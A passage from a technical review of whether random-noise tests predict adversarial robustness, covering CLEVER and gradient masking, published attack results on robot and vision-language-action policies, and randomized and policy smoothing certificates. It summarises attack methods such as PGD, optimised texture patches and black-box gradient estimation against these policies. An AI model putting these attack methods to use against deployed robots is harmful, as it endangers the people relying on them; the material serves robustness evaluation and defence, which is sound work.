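A more extreme exception is a network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially to recognise handwritten digits. It was more robust to small worst-case changes than an ordinary network, but its accuracy was only 78.2% in Gaussian noise, against 96.9% for the ordinary network, and 27.5% against 81.4% when random black specks were added. Ranking the two networks by their accuracy in noise would therefore put them in the wrong order for worst-case robustness. Ford and colleagues attribute this to strongly non-linear behaviour. The network seems to have learned to threshold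 its input, which removes small changes to nearly black or nearly white pixels.

Part of the link holds even if the boundary isn't flat. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, for any classifier with error rate μ below one half, at least half of the noisy images lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Errors in noise therefore prove that small perturbations can cause errors in many of those noisy images. Finding no errors in a sample proves much less. Even with very strong noise (σ = 0.6), the distance could exceed 5 only if the error rate were below 10⁻¹⁵, which no tester can verify by counting failures. The same geometry underlies randomized smoothing, which gets guarantees from random samples by changing how the model makes its predictions.

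Testing with noise also exposed false improvements. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing, that had appeared to work only because they kept attacks from getting useful gradients. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. A defence that appears to bring a large gain under attack but shows none in noise is therefore suspect, although the digit network shows that the gain may occasionally be real.

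Ordinary test errors and adversarial errors may not share a single cause. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) later used an artificial classification problem with a known boundary between classes. Ordinary errors were mostly near that boundary, on images that people also find difficult, while adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere. Restricting the attacker to images that the problem could naturally produce removed 90% of the adversarial errors, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. Mistakes on clean images may therefore be a poorer guide to adversarial robustness than mistakes on noisy ones, because noise moves images outside the natural set much as an attack does.

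### Between noise and attack

In *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, Rossolini (2026) asked whether attacks on image classifiers give a fair picture of the risk from random changes. He first compared attacks on the network ResNet-50 with up to 700,000 random perturbations per image, counting an image as a failure if any of them changed the answer. Even so, random search found far fewer failures than the attacks and came close only at large perturbation budgets, as the √(2 ln N) rule would suggest.

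He then mixed the two by multiplying the direction v that an attack had found by a number κ, adding Gaussian noise, and rescaling the result to the size of the attack. When κ = 0, the result is pure noise, and as κ grows, the draws turn towards the attack. The average cosine of the angle between a draw and v is about κ/√(D + κ²), where 0 means no alignment and 1 means perfect alignment. He used κ = D^(1/4) as a reference point at which draws still resemble noise. For ImageNet photographs, this κ is about 19, and the cosine is only 0.05.

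On ResNet-50, with a Euclidean budget of 2, three of the attacks gave these results:

| Attack that supplied the direction | Success of the attack itself | Failures among noisy draws at the reference κ |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 100.0% | 6.9% |
| One-step gradient attack | 88.3% | 20.0% |
| Rossolini's attack, which adds noise while optimising | 97.3% | 26.6% |

PGD was the strongest attack, but its directions lost most of their effect when mixed with noise. κ had to reach 56 for PGD before 25% of the draws failed, but only 25 for the one-step attack. This couldn't happen if the boundary were a single flat surface, because the best attack direction would also be the best one to mix with noise. The strongest attacks seem to exploit places where the boundary bends, so neither a linear approximation nor random noise can fully measure their effect.

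Rossolini reports similar patterns for a pixel budget, but those results are harder to interpret. The appendix describes rescaling each Gaussian draw by its largest entry, which leaves most of the other entries at a fraction of the budget. This makes the draws weaker than sign noise, which uses the full budget for every entry, and accounts for some of the gap.

He also ranked images by their failure rate in pure noise and again at higher values of κ, using his own attack for the direction. The rankings correlated strongly at small κ, but the correlation began to fall quickly around the reference point and kept falling as the draws became more like an attack. Noise is therefore a poor guide to which images are vulnerable to the worst case. Nearly random noise caused high failure rates mainly on images that the classifier was already unsure about, while more directed changes also affected images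 that it classified with confidence.

Ranking whole networks may be easier, because differences between individual images average out. In his results for a Euclidean budget of 1, draws at the reference κ made VGG-16 fail most often (19.9%), followed by ResNet-50 (12.8%), WideResNet-101 (10.8%) and ViT-B (6.1%). The success rates of 20-step PGD were 99.9%, 99.9%, 99.7% and 86.6%, respectively. The rankings agree, but PGD succeeds so often on the first three networks that only ViT-B is clearly different. The draws also needed an attack to supply the direction, so these results compare nearly random noise with the worst case and do not yet test a low-compute proxy.

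### Gradients at random points

Noise measures ‖w‖₂, while the attacker exploits ‖w‖₁, which a tester with access to the weights can compute directly. CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), uses this idea. It samples random points near an image and computes a gradient at each one instead of only recording the output.

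Let g be the margin, the classifier's score for its chosen class minus its score for a rival class. The answer changes when g falls to zero. If g can change by at most L per unit of perturbation anywhere within a radius R of the image, no perturbation smaller than g/L can bring it to zero. L is called the local Lipschitz constant. For a pixel budget, it is the largest value of ‖∇g‖₁ in that region, and CLEVER estimates it in four steps:

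1. Draw batches of random points within radius R of the image.
2. Compute the gradient norm at each point and keep the largest value in each batch.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, a standard distribution for maxima that have an upper limit, and take that limit as the estimate of L.
4. Divide the margin by L. The score is the result or R, whichever is smaller.

A robot policy with continuous actions has no margin between classes, so a tester would have to choose the largest acceptable action shift. If an input change of 8/255 can move the gripper command by 8.8 mm and the task tolerates 4 mm, a linear policy would score about 3.6/255. In the two-policy example, the policies' scores under this method would differ 22-fold, whereas random noise gave them the same score. *A Survey on Trust Metrics for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2021) lists CLEVER as a possible measure for robots, and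 the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still includes it among methods for estimating L.

Weng and colleagues report that the scores agreed with the perturbation sizes that strong attacks needed on several large image classifiers. Later results from the same group show that this agreement can be loose. On a small CIFAR-10 network, attacks aimed at a random wrong class needed perturbations averaging 0.264, more than five times the average score of 0.049. On a large ImageNet network, they needed perturbations averaging 0.528, only about 1.5 times the average score of 0.356. A lower bound should be smaller than the perturbations attacks need, but a developer can't calculate the size of a successful attack from the score without knowing which ratio applies.

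CLEVER also takes a fair amount of computation. The small-network experiment used 100 batches of 200 points, or 20,000 gradients for each image and target class, while a 200-step PGD attack on the same image needs 200 gradients. CLEVER's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on one attack's objective or step size.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that CLEVER can fail in much the same way as attacks do. Under gradient masking, a network has adversarial inputs, but its gradients are useless for finding them. In his example, a fragile network first rounds each pixel value to one of 255 levels. The rounding function is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps between levels. A random point almost certainly lands on a flat part, where the gradient is zero, so CLEVER treats the network as constant and gives it the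 highest possible score. But the rounding barely changes the image, and the network is as fragile as before.

The theory behind CLEVER excludes functions with sudden jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp. The function then meets the theory's conditions, and narrowing the ramps makes the chance of sampling a point on one arbitrarily small. Rounding errors in an ordinary network can have the same effect, for instance when a unit saturates and its computed gradient becomes exactly zero. Goodfellow notes that CLEVER only estimates a bound, and its output does not indicate when this problem occurs.

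The CLEVER group replied the same year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). They argued that the method is for developers who can see the whole network and can therefore work around a rounding layer. They run the layer normally in the forward direction but ignore it when computing the gradient, on the grounds that its output is almost the same as its input. They tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs, excluding any the network misclassified. The masking layers no longer inflated the score, which for attacks aimed at a random class averaged 0.356 without a masking layer, 0.262 with coarse rounding and 0.278 with JPEG compression.

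This answers the staircase example only when the developer knows about the masking. Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates if its user knew the cause of the problem and removed it. He was concerned about users who get a good score and have no reason to look for a problem. The reply mentions two safeguards, computing gradients before the final softmax layer and sampling many points, but neither would necessarily reveal saturated units deep inside a network. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes measuring the extent of masking directly, so that evaluators don't have to design a special attack for every suspicious network.

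A noise test uses no gradients, so it can check gradient-based scores with little compute. For a nearly linear policy, sign noise of size ε should shift an action by about ε‖w‖₂, and the tester can compute ‖w‖₂ from the gradient. With Goodfellow's staircase, the predicted shift is zero, but noise of 8/255 crosses several steps and moves the action as usual. A large mismatch means that the gradients are masked or that the policy is far from linear, and either way a score based on those gradients is unreliable. The check would still miss some vulnerable policies. Jiang's defended policy might well have passed, because the encoder's gradient and its response to the original patch had shrunk together, but the tuned patch still defeated the policy.

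## What random-noise tests have shown on robot policies

Several research groups have tested the same robot policies with both random noise and optimised attacks. Most used noise as a control, to check that an attack's damage comes from its optimisation and not just from changing the image. Trinh and colleagues instead used it to represent real camera disturbances, such as sensor noise. None of the groups proposed using noise to predict the attack's result. Their figures still allow a first test of that idea, although they cover few policies and the noise is not always the same size as the attack.

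### How much of the damage noise reproduces

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, tested policies on a physical da Vinci surgical robot. In the debridement task, the robot had to lift a piece of foam off a soft phantom and drop it in a container. In the suturing task, it had to push a needle through a phantom wound. They trained three policies for each task: π0, a diffusion policy and ACT (Action Chunking Transformer), which also outputs actions in chunks. The table gives the number of successes in each policy's ten attempts per task under each condition.

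| Task | Policy | Clean images | Random noise | Universal perturbation | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debridement | ACT | 9 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Debridement | Diffusion policy | 9 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Debridement | π0 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Suturing | ACT | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Suturing | Diffusion policy | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Suturing | π0 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

A third attack, in which a trained network makes changes that look like shifts in brightness or contrast, also reduced every policy's success rate to zero. Averaged over the three attacks and both tasks, success fell by 63 percentage points for ACT and 67 for the diffusion policy. Jin and colleagues also report a 67-point drop for π0, but the results in their tables average 57.

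Noise lowered the total from 43 successes in 60 runs to 40, a fall of 5 percentage points. The margin of error on that difference is about 16 points, so noise may have had a moderate effect that these runs were too few to detect. Its effect was clearly much smaller than that of PGD, which left no successes. On the debridement task, noisy and PGD-attacked images both scored 0.96 to 0.97 on SSIM, a measure of image similarity on which identical images score 1, so larger changes to the images don't explain PGD's greater effect.

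Jin and colleagues suggest that the policies tolerated noise because their image encoders were pretrained and the demonstrations already contained real camera noise. If so, a noise test partly measures how noisy the training images were, which has little to do with robustness to an attacker.

Noise can also do a lot of damage. *BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026) tested three world-action models and reports noise results for two of them. The joint model predicts images and actions together, while the IDM model first predicts the future and then infers the actions from it. Each figure below covers all 40 LIBERO tasks, with 20 runs per task and a budget of about 8/255.

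| Model | Clean images | Random noise | Black-box attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 98.1% | 71.0% | 61.5% | 49.2% |
| IDM | 98.4% | 75.2% | 66.1% | 52.8% |

In Li, Yang and Wang's tests, random noise did nearly three-quarters as much damage as their black-box attack and about half as much as the white-box attack, although they conclude that random perturbations are much weaker than targeted ones.

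The black-box attack's results are close to those of random noise partly because the attack gets so little information about the gradient. It can't compute the gradient directly, so each time the robot plans new movements, it tries eight random directions, measures how the action changes along each one, and adjusts the perturbation accordingly. Eight directions reveal very little about a gradient with many thousands of entries. Validating a noise test against this attack alone would show a gap of only 9 or 10 points between the success rates under noise and under attack. The gap is about 22 points for the white-box attack, and a better-tuned attack might widen it further.

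Noise therefore lowered the surgical policies' scores by about 5 points and the world-action models' scores by 23 to 27. A useful proxy has to vary between policies like this, but the variation also has to match how the policies differ under attack. In *BadWAM*, the order matches, since the joint model does worse than the IDM model in every column except the clean one, where they are nearly equal. With only two models, however, the order would match by chance half the time.

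### Random textures and the choice of score

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar control in *DMT-Attack* for attacks that replace part of the image. They used an image generator to make natural-looking textures, such as a tablecloth pattern, and searched for ones that made a policy fail. The control used natural textures that had not gone through this search. Every texture occupied the same region in the upper left of the image. For each method, they chose one of four candidate textures in short validation runs, then tested it 30 times on each of the four LIBERO suites with each of π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, for a total of 240 test runs per method.

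The main score is the share of runs that fail with the texture in place, among those that succeeded with a plain black, white or red area in the same position. It averaged 19.7% for random natural textures, 40.2% to 44.7% for three existing patch attacks and 57.9% for the new attack. By this measure, an arbitrary texture seems to do about a third as much damage as the best optimised one.

This overstates the effect of random textures, because the score counts runs that change from success to failure but not the reverse. On the suite that varies the objects, OpenVLA-OFT lost 6 of its 18 successes when the random texture was added, but it also succeeded in 8 runs that it had failed before, so its success rate rose from 60% to 67%. Over all 240 runs, random textures reduced the success rate from 84.2% to 79.2%, while the optimised textures reduced it to 40.0%.

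The choice of score matters even more when ranking cases by fragility. Across the eight combinations of two policies and four suites, the rankings under random and optimised textures agree moderately well when the score is the share of successes lost (Spearman's ρ = 0.63), but show no correlation when it is the fall in the success rate (ρ = 0).

The two rankings probably agree partly because some combinations are unstable. When small differences decide whether a run succeeds, any new texture will turn some successes into failures, whether or not it was optimised. This instability raises the share of successes lost under both kinds of texture, for a reason unrelated to attacks. Even without this problem, a ρ of 0.63 from eight cases is weak evidence, since an unrelated ranking would reach a ρ at least that high about one time in twenty.

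The type of random texture also matters. In a separate experiment, Xia and colleagues tested π0.5 on tasks not used to choose the textures. Patches of random coloured pixels turned only 1.7% of successes into failures, compared with 34.7% for the optimised textures. In the main experiment, random natural textures turned an average of 7.5% of π0.5's successes into failures. The two experiments used different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but a patch of coloured noise may well be an especially easy test. The optimised textures are themselves far from the worst case for π0.5, which fails almost completely with Tae and Lee's white-box patch over the gripper.

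### Whether noise puts policies in the right order

Kalra and colleagues provide the most useful figures for ranking, because they tested five kinds of policy on the same three simulated tasks. In addition to the can task, the robot had to lift a cube (Lift) and fit a square nut over a rod (Square). The policies were:

- vanilla BC, which predicts a single action by minimising squared error;
- LSTM-GMM, which has a memory of earlier images and predicts a mixture of possible actions;
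- IBC, which scores many candidate actions and picks the best;
- a diffusion policy;
- VQ-BET, a transformer that selects actions from a learned set of codes and then refines them.

The budget was 16/256 for both cameras. For the noise control, they drew each pixel's change uniformly within this budget. The table also includes their universal perturbation, optimised either on a separately trained policy of the same kind (grey-box) or on the policy under test (white-box). The clean and white-box figures come from 150 runs each, and the grey-box figures from 60.

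| Task | Policy | Clean | Random noise | Grey-box attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | Vanilla BC | 97% | 100% | 77% | 7% |
| Lift | LSTM-GMM | 95% | 41% | 23% | 0% |
| Lift | IBC | 76% | 76% | 83% | 69% |
| Lift | Diffusion policy | 100% | 100% | 97% | 47% |
| Lift | VQ-BET | 100% | 100% | 100% | 41% |
| Can | Vanilla BC | 76% | 72% | 2% | 0% |
| Can | LSTM-GMM | 90% | 83% | 48% | 5% |
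| Can | IBC | 2% | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| Can | Diffusion policy | 97% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Can | VQ-BET | 97% | 93% | 30% | 1% |
| Square | Vanilla BC | 50% | 64% | 7% | 0% |
| Square | LSTM-GMM | 51% | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| Square | IBC | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Square | Diffusion policy | 96% | 96% | 12% | 1% |
| Square | VQ-BET | 59% | 68% | 10% | 2% |

On the can task, the diffusion policy is the best of the five under noise, at 99%, and the worst under the grey-box attack, at 0%. On Square, it is the best under both. The rank correlations between noise and attack vary accordingly:

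| Task | Grey-box, without VQ-BET | Grey-box, all five policies | White-box, all five policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Can | −0.40 | −0.20 | −0.21 |
| Square | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.37 |

The Square and can results tell us little about how well noise ranks policies, because each compares only four. The rank correlation is 0.95 on Square, which is almost perfect agreement, but −0.4 on the can task, where noise tends to reverse the order. Four policies can be ranked in 24 ways. On Square, two of these give 0.95, the highest value possible there because LSTM-GMM and IBC tie at zero under attack, so a random ranking would match the result once in 12 attempts. On the can task, nine of the 24 give −0.4 or lower, so a random ranking would do at least as badly more than a third of the time.

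The attack results are also uncertain. On Square, the diffusion policy, VQ-BET and vanilla BC score 12%, 10% and 7% under the grey-box attack. Each score comes from 60 runs and has a margin of error of 6 to 8 points, so the true order of the three policies could easily be different.

Part of the high correlation on Square comes from how well the policies do the task without noise or attacks. IBC never succeeded in its clean runs, so it comes last under noise and near the bottom under attack. The clean success rate alone has a rank correlation of 0.82 with the grey-box results on Square. On the can task, noise changed no policy's success rate by more than 7 points, so the noise test mostly ranks the policies by competence. That ranking would be useful only if competent policies were also robust, and the diffusion policy is competent but not robust.

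The white-box column is the closest to a worst case, but on the can task and Square every policy scores 5% or below, too close together to rank meaningfully and compare with the noise results. Only on Lift do the scores differ enough. LSTM-GMM is the weakest policy there under both noise and attack, but vanilla BC, the diffusion policy and VQ-BET all score 100% under noise and 7%, 47% and 41% under attack.

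Trinh and colleagues report the results most favourable to noise as a proxy. They compared OpenVLA-OFT with two models that do some form of reasoning before acting. DeepThinkVLA writes out a plan in words, while RD-VLA repeatedly refines an internal state. Each figure below averages 600 runs on LIBERO. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Condition | DeepThinkVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | RD-VLA |
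|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 93.0% | 96.5% | 89.2% |
| Noise, σ = 0.01 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 87.5% |
| Noise, σ = 0.05 | 93.3% | 90.2% | 73.8% |
| Noise, σ = 0.1 | 93.3% | 96.0% | 54.2% |
| Noise, σ = 0.2 | 92.7% | 89.0% | 14.8% |
| PGD, 4/255 | 75.5% | 35.2% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 49.8% | 18.2% | 0.0% |

RD-VLA is by far the weakest of the three models under both strong noise and PGD, and noise at σ = 0.2 ranks all three in the same order as PGD. A developer choosing among them could have ruled out RD-VLA from the noise test alone, which requires no gradients.

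The noise test is much less informative about the other two. At σ = 0.2, DeepThinkVLA leads OpenVLA-OFT by 3.7 points, a difference that Trinh and colleagues found was not statistically significant. At σ = 0.1, OpenVLA-OFT is ahead. Under PGD at 8/255, they differ by almost 32 points. OpenVLA-OFT keeps over nine-tenths of its clean success under the strongest noise but only about one-fifth under PGD.

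The strength of the noise matters too. A σ of 0.2 is 51 steps out of 255, more than six times the largest change PGD could make to any pixel. At σ = 0.05, or about 13 steps, RD-VLA still succeeded in 73.8% of its runs, but it never succeeded against PGD with only 4 steps. With noise matched to the attack budget, RD-VLA would have looked somewhat weaker than the others, but a tester would not have predicted its complete failure under PGD.

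Measuring the action shift instead of the success rate doesn't improve the ranking here. At σ = 0.2, the average shift was 0.11 for OpenVLA-OFT, 0.37 for DeepThinkVLA and 0.92 for RD-VLA. RD-VLA again comes last, but OpenVLA-OFT now shifts only about a third as much as DeepThinkVLA, even though it is much more fragile under PGD. Its small shift under noise doesn't protect it, because an optimised attack pushes the policy in sensitive directions that random noise almost never hits.

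### Reading a failed test and a passed one

An attacker could also apply any noise that stays within the perturbation budget, so a policy's success rate under such noise is an upper limit on its success rate under the best attack with the same budget, apart from sampling error. LSTM-GMM's fall from 95% to 41% on Lift is evidence of a serious weakness even without an optimised attack, and the white-box attack reduced its success rate to zero. Similarly, the two world-action models' success rates under the best attack at 8/255 could not have been higher than about 71% and 75%.

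This argument doesn't apply to noise that exceeds the budget. RD-VLA's collapse at σ = 0.2 correctly suggested that the model was vulnerable, but only PGD established that it also fails at 8/255. A model that does badly in strong noise could still be robust to small worst-case changes, as Mądry and colleagues' digit network was. None of the robot policies discussed here behaved that way, but none had received the same kind of adversarial training.

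A policy's success rate under random noise is only an upper limit on its success rate under attack, so a policy can pass a noise test and still fail when attacked. The diffusion policy on the can task had a 99% success rate under noise and 0% under attack. Noise also had little effect on the three surgical policies, but PGD caused all of them to fail.

The results of Kalra and colleagues give a rough idea of how often a policy passes a random-noise test but is still fragile under attack. Thirteen of their 15 combinations of policy and task have a clean success rate of at least 50%. For this estimate, a policy passes the noise test if it keeps at least 90% of its clean success, and counts as fragile if it succeeds in fewer than half of its runs under the white-box attack.

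| | Fragile under attack | Not fragile under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the noise test | 10 | 1 |
| Fails the noise test | 2 | 0 |

Both combinations that fail the noise test, LSTM-GMM on Lift and on Square, fall to 0% success under attack. But the test also passes 10 of the 12 fragile combinations, a false-negative rate of 83%. IBC on Lift is the only combination that passes and is not fragile. The 90% cut-off is arbitrary, but raising it to 95% helps only a little. The test then also flags vanilla BC and LSTM-GMM on the can task, but it still passes 8 of the 12 fragile combinations.

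These 13 cases cover only three tasks, one encoder design and one type of attack, so 83% is not an estimate for robot policies in general. It is still far too high to justify deploying a policy because it passed the test. Developers can sensibly run the test first, reject or repair any policy that fails, and then run attacks on those that pass.

How much this saves depends on whether the runs take place in simulation or on a real robot. In simulation, a noise test takes roughly a tenth of the computing time of a ten-step PGD test with the same number of runs, based on the run times that Trinh and colleagues measured. On the surgical robot, noise took 0.1 milliseconds per image, while PGD took about 3 seconds for π0 and nearly 5 for the diffusion policy. With either method, though, the robot has to attempt the task in every run, and someone has to put the foam back afterward.

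## What random samples can guarantee

An ordinary noise test gives only an upper limit on a policy's success rate under attack. Random samples can also give a lower limit, but only for a modified model that adds noise to its own inputs. This method is called randomized smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the tightest possible guarantee for Gaussian noise.

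### A majority vote among noisy copies

Take a classifier that looks at an image and answers "can" or "no can". Its smoothed version makes many copies of the image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the original classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy receives that answer. The smoothed classifier's answer then stays the same under any perturbation with a Euclidean length (ℓ2 norm) below

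R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With more than two possible answers, R is (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most common and second most common answers.

Cohen and colleagues proved this by finding the classifier that is easiest to attack among all those with the same p. Its decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the perturbation δ. The perturbation shifts the noisy copies towards that boundary, which reduces the majority's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). This share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than R. The proof assumes nothing about the network and uses no gradients, so gradient masking can't inflate the result as it can with CLEVER.

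R has the same formula as Ford and colleagues' distance to the nearest error, with μ = 1 − p, but here it holds for a boundary of any shape. The guarantee covers only the smoothed model. The original model might give a wrong answer in a tiny region next to the clean image. Noisy copies would almost never land there, so p would hardly change, but an attacker could exploit the region if the developer deployed the original.

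A tester has to estimate p from samples and use a lower confidence bound. If all n noisy copies agree, p is at least α^(1/n) with confidence 1 − α. For 1,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, this gives p ≥ 0.9931 and a radius of about 2.46σ, or 0.62 at σ = 0.25. If 10 of the 1,000 disagree, the radius falls to about 2σ. Extra samples increase the largest possible radius only slowly:

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Certified radius at 99.9% confidence |
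|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |

Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies of each ImageNet photograph to calculate a radius, which took 110 seconds per photograph on one GPU. Classifying a photograph with the smoothed classifier, without calculating a radius, took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies.

They also had to train the original classifier on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean ones may not recognise anything in strong noise. Accuracy still fell as σ rose. At σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier was right on 67% of the photographs, and right with a certified radius of at least 0.5 on 49%. At σ = 1, it was right on 44%, and right with a certified radius of at least 3 on 12%.

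### How much of a pixel budget the radius covers

These radii are small compared with the attacks in a typical robot evaluation. An attacker who changes all 49,152 values of a 128 by 128 colour image by 8/255 produces a perturbation of Euclidean length √49,152 × 8/255 ≈ 6.96. Certifying a radius that large with 1,000 agreeing copies would require a σ of about 2.8, where black is 0 and white is 1. Noise that strong would completely hide the can. Even with 100,000 agreeing copies, σ would have to be about 1.8.

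At a more realistic σ of 0.25, the radius of 0.62 covers either a change of about 0.7 steps out of 255 to every value, which is less than the smallest change an 8-bit image can store, or a change of 8 steps to about 385 of the values. The radius is much too small to cover many patches, since a patch over 5% of the image can have a Euclidean length of almost 50.

Cohen and colleagues note that larger images tolerate more noise, because neighbouring pixels partly average it out. This doesn't help against an attack that can change each pixel by up to 8/255, because doubling an image's width and height roughly doubles the σ it can tolerate but also doubles the attack's Euclidean length. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), other kinds of noise can certify regions of other shapes, but there is also a line of negative results about smoothing.

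### Medians for continuous actions

A policy with continuous actions has no majority answer, because each noisy copy produces a slightly different movement. A tester can use the median instead. If an attack has Euclidean length ε, the median command under attack must stay between the Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) percentiles of the commands without attack. For an attack of length σ, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles.

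Suppose the can policy's sideways command has a median of 10 mm over many noisy copies, with the 16th percentile at 9.2 mm and the 84th at 10.9 mm. Apart from sampling error, no attack of length σ can move the median command outside that range. This technique is called percentile smoothing. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) use it in *CROP* and credit its proof to Chiang and colleagues, who used it for object detection.

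The range is useful only if the noisy copies produce similar actions. If a diffusion policy steers left round an obstacle for half the copies and right for the other half, the range covers both routes. An action also has seven numbers, and taking the median of each separately can give a movement that the policy did not produce for any copy.

### From one action to a complete run

A limit on each action still doesn't limit how often the task fails, because small errors in the same direction can add up. The attacker can also watch how the robot responds to one noisy image and choose the next perturbation accordingly. Cohen and colleagues' proof requires the noisy inputs to follow a Gaussian distribution shifted by a fixed amount, and they no longer do when the attacker adapts in this way.

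Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, solved this problem by certifying the outcome of the whole run. Their policy adds one new draw of Gaussian noise to each observation and acts on the result. If it succeeds with probability p when nobody attacks it, then under any attack, including an adaptive one, it succeeds with probability at least

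Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

B is the attacker's budget for the entire run. It limits the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of all the perturbations. The attacker may divide this budget unevenly and use most of it at critical moments. Kumar and colleagues proved that the worst case over all tasks and policies is no worse than an attack that uses the whole budget to change a single value of the first observation.

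This guarantee covers the closed-loop success rate. The tester only has to run the task with noise and count the successes, so the method works for both discrete and continuous actions. For example, if the can policy succeeds in 95% of noisy runs at σ = 0.25, it will succeed in at least 74% of runs under any attack with B = 0.25, and in at least 36% with B = 0.5.

But B has to cover every frame. Changing every value of a 128 by 128 image by 8/255 in each of 100 frames gives B ≈ 70, and the guaranteed success rate is then essentially zero. The best noise result that Trinh and colleagues reported also guarantees little. DeepThinkVLA succeeded in 92.7% of 600 runs at σ = 0.2. If the noise was new for each image, the noisy policy is guaranteed to succeed at least half the time only while B is below about 0.26. Changing every value of a single 128 by 128 image by 4/255 already gives B ≈ 3.5.

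Kumar and colleagues tested their method on four simple tasks:

- Cartpole, in which the agent balances a pole and observes four numbers;
- Mountain Car, which has a continuous action, the car's acceleration;
- a version of the Atari game Pong that ends after one point, played from greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels;
- Freeway, another Atari game, stopped after 250 steps.

On Cartpole and one-point Pong, the smoothed agents' guaranteed average score against any attack was higher than undefended agents' score under a specific attack. This is a meaningful result, but the agents were trained with noise and the perturbations were much smaller than in a typical pixel attack. The method gave no useful guarantee for a full game of Pong, played to 21 points, because the proof allows for one early perturbation ruining everything that follows, even though each point in Pong is nearly a fresh start.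 *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a later method that calculates the lower limit on the average score directly by optimisation.

They used 10,000 episodes for each task. One-point Pong takes less than half a second per episode, so this took little more than an hour. At 30 seconds per run, 10,000 simulated robot runs would take 83 GPU-hours, compared with 50 GPU-hours for the 600 runs under ten-step PGD in the earlier example. On a physical robot, the same number of runs at two minutes each would take two weeks of continuous work. Fewer runs still give a valid guarantee, but a weaker one.

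### Three certificates in CROP

CROP (Certifying Robust Policies) presents three certificates for agents trained by Q-learning. These agents estimate the future score of each available action and choose the action with the highest estimate. The attacker can change every observation by a Euclidean distance of up to ε.

| Certificate | Guarantee | What the tester runs | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
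| CROP-LoAct | The chosen action at one step stays the same | Many noisy copies of each observation | No limit on the total score |
| CROP-GRe | Lower limit on the mean or a percentile of the total score | Many complete runs, with one noise draw per step | Doesn't hold against adaptive attackers |
| CROP-LoRe | Lower limit on the total score from one starting state | Noisy copies at every state the attack could lead to | Computing time can grow exponentially |

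CROP-GRe treats the noise over a whole run as one long vector, so an attack of length ε at each of H steps has a total length of ε√H. For a run of 100 steps, it can therefore certify a perturbation at each step that is a tenth as long as it could for a single step. CROP-LoRe avoids this loss by building a tree of all the action sequences an attacker could cause and taking the lowest score among them. The tree requires a short list of possible actions and a simulator that behaves identically every time, so the method doesn't suit a robot arm with seven continuous commands.

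Wu and colleagues applied the certificates to nine training methods on Pong, Freeway, CartPole and a driving simulation called Highway. The certified action radii largely agreed with earlier attack results on which methods were robust, which is some evidence that a certificate can rank policies. But the ranking depended on the task: one method ranked highest on Freeway and another on Pong. Some methods had the same score under PGD but very different certificates. Either the attack missed real weaknesses or the certificate was much looser for some methods than for others, and these results can't show which.

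The radius for individual actions also rose and fell regularly during a game of Pong. A robot developer could use the same measurement to find the moments in a task when the policy is fragile, perhaps just before a grasp, and aim attacks at those moments.

### Vision-language models and robot commands

Smoothing also has to handle models that can phrase the same correct answer in many ways. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a second classifier to sort each response into a category, and then certifies the category. In one example, the classifier maps a VLA model's response to one of several service-robot commands. The theory requires a limit on the second classifier's error rate. Such a certificate could guarantee that the model still chooses "pick up the can", but not that the gripper reaches it.

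They also report that 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies are enough, with minimal loss, but the loss depends on the input. Going from 100,000 copies to 1,000 lowers the largest possible radius, reached when all copies agree, from 3.81σ to 2.46σ. If a tenth of the copies disagree, the same reduction lowers the radius only from about 1.3σ to 1.1σ.

### A large radius on a poor policy

Ahmed (2026; *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*) calculated certified radii for policies that steer four simulated robots across an 8-by-8 grid. Each robot sees the 5-by-5 block of cells around it and chooses one of five actions. Ahmed compared an ordinary policy with two trained on attacked observations. The second of these was also trained to increase its certified radius (radius training). Two further policies received radius training only as a separate, later step.

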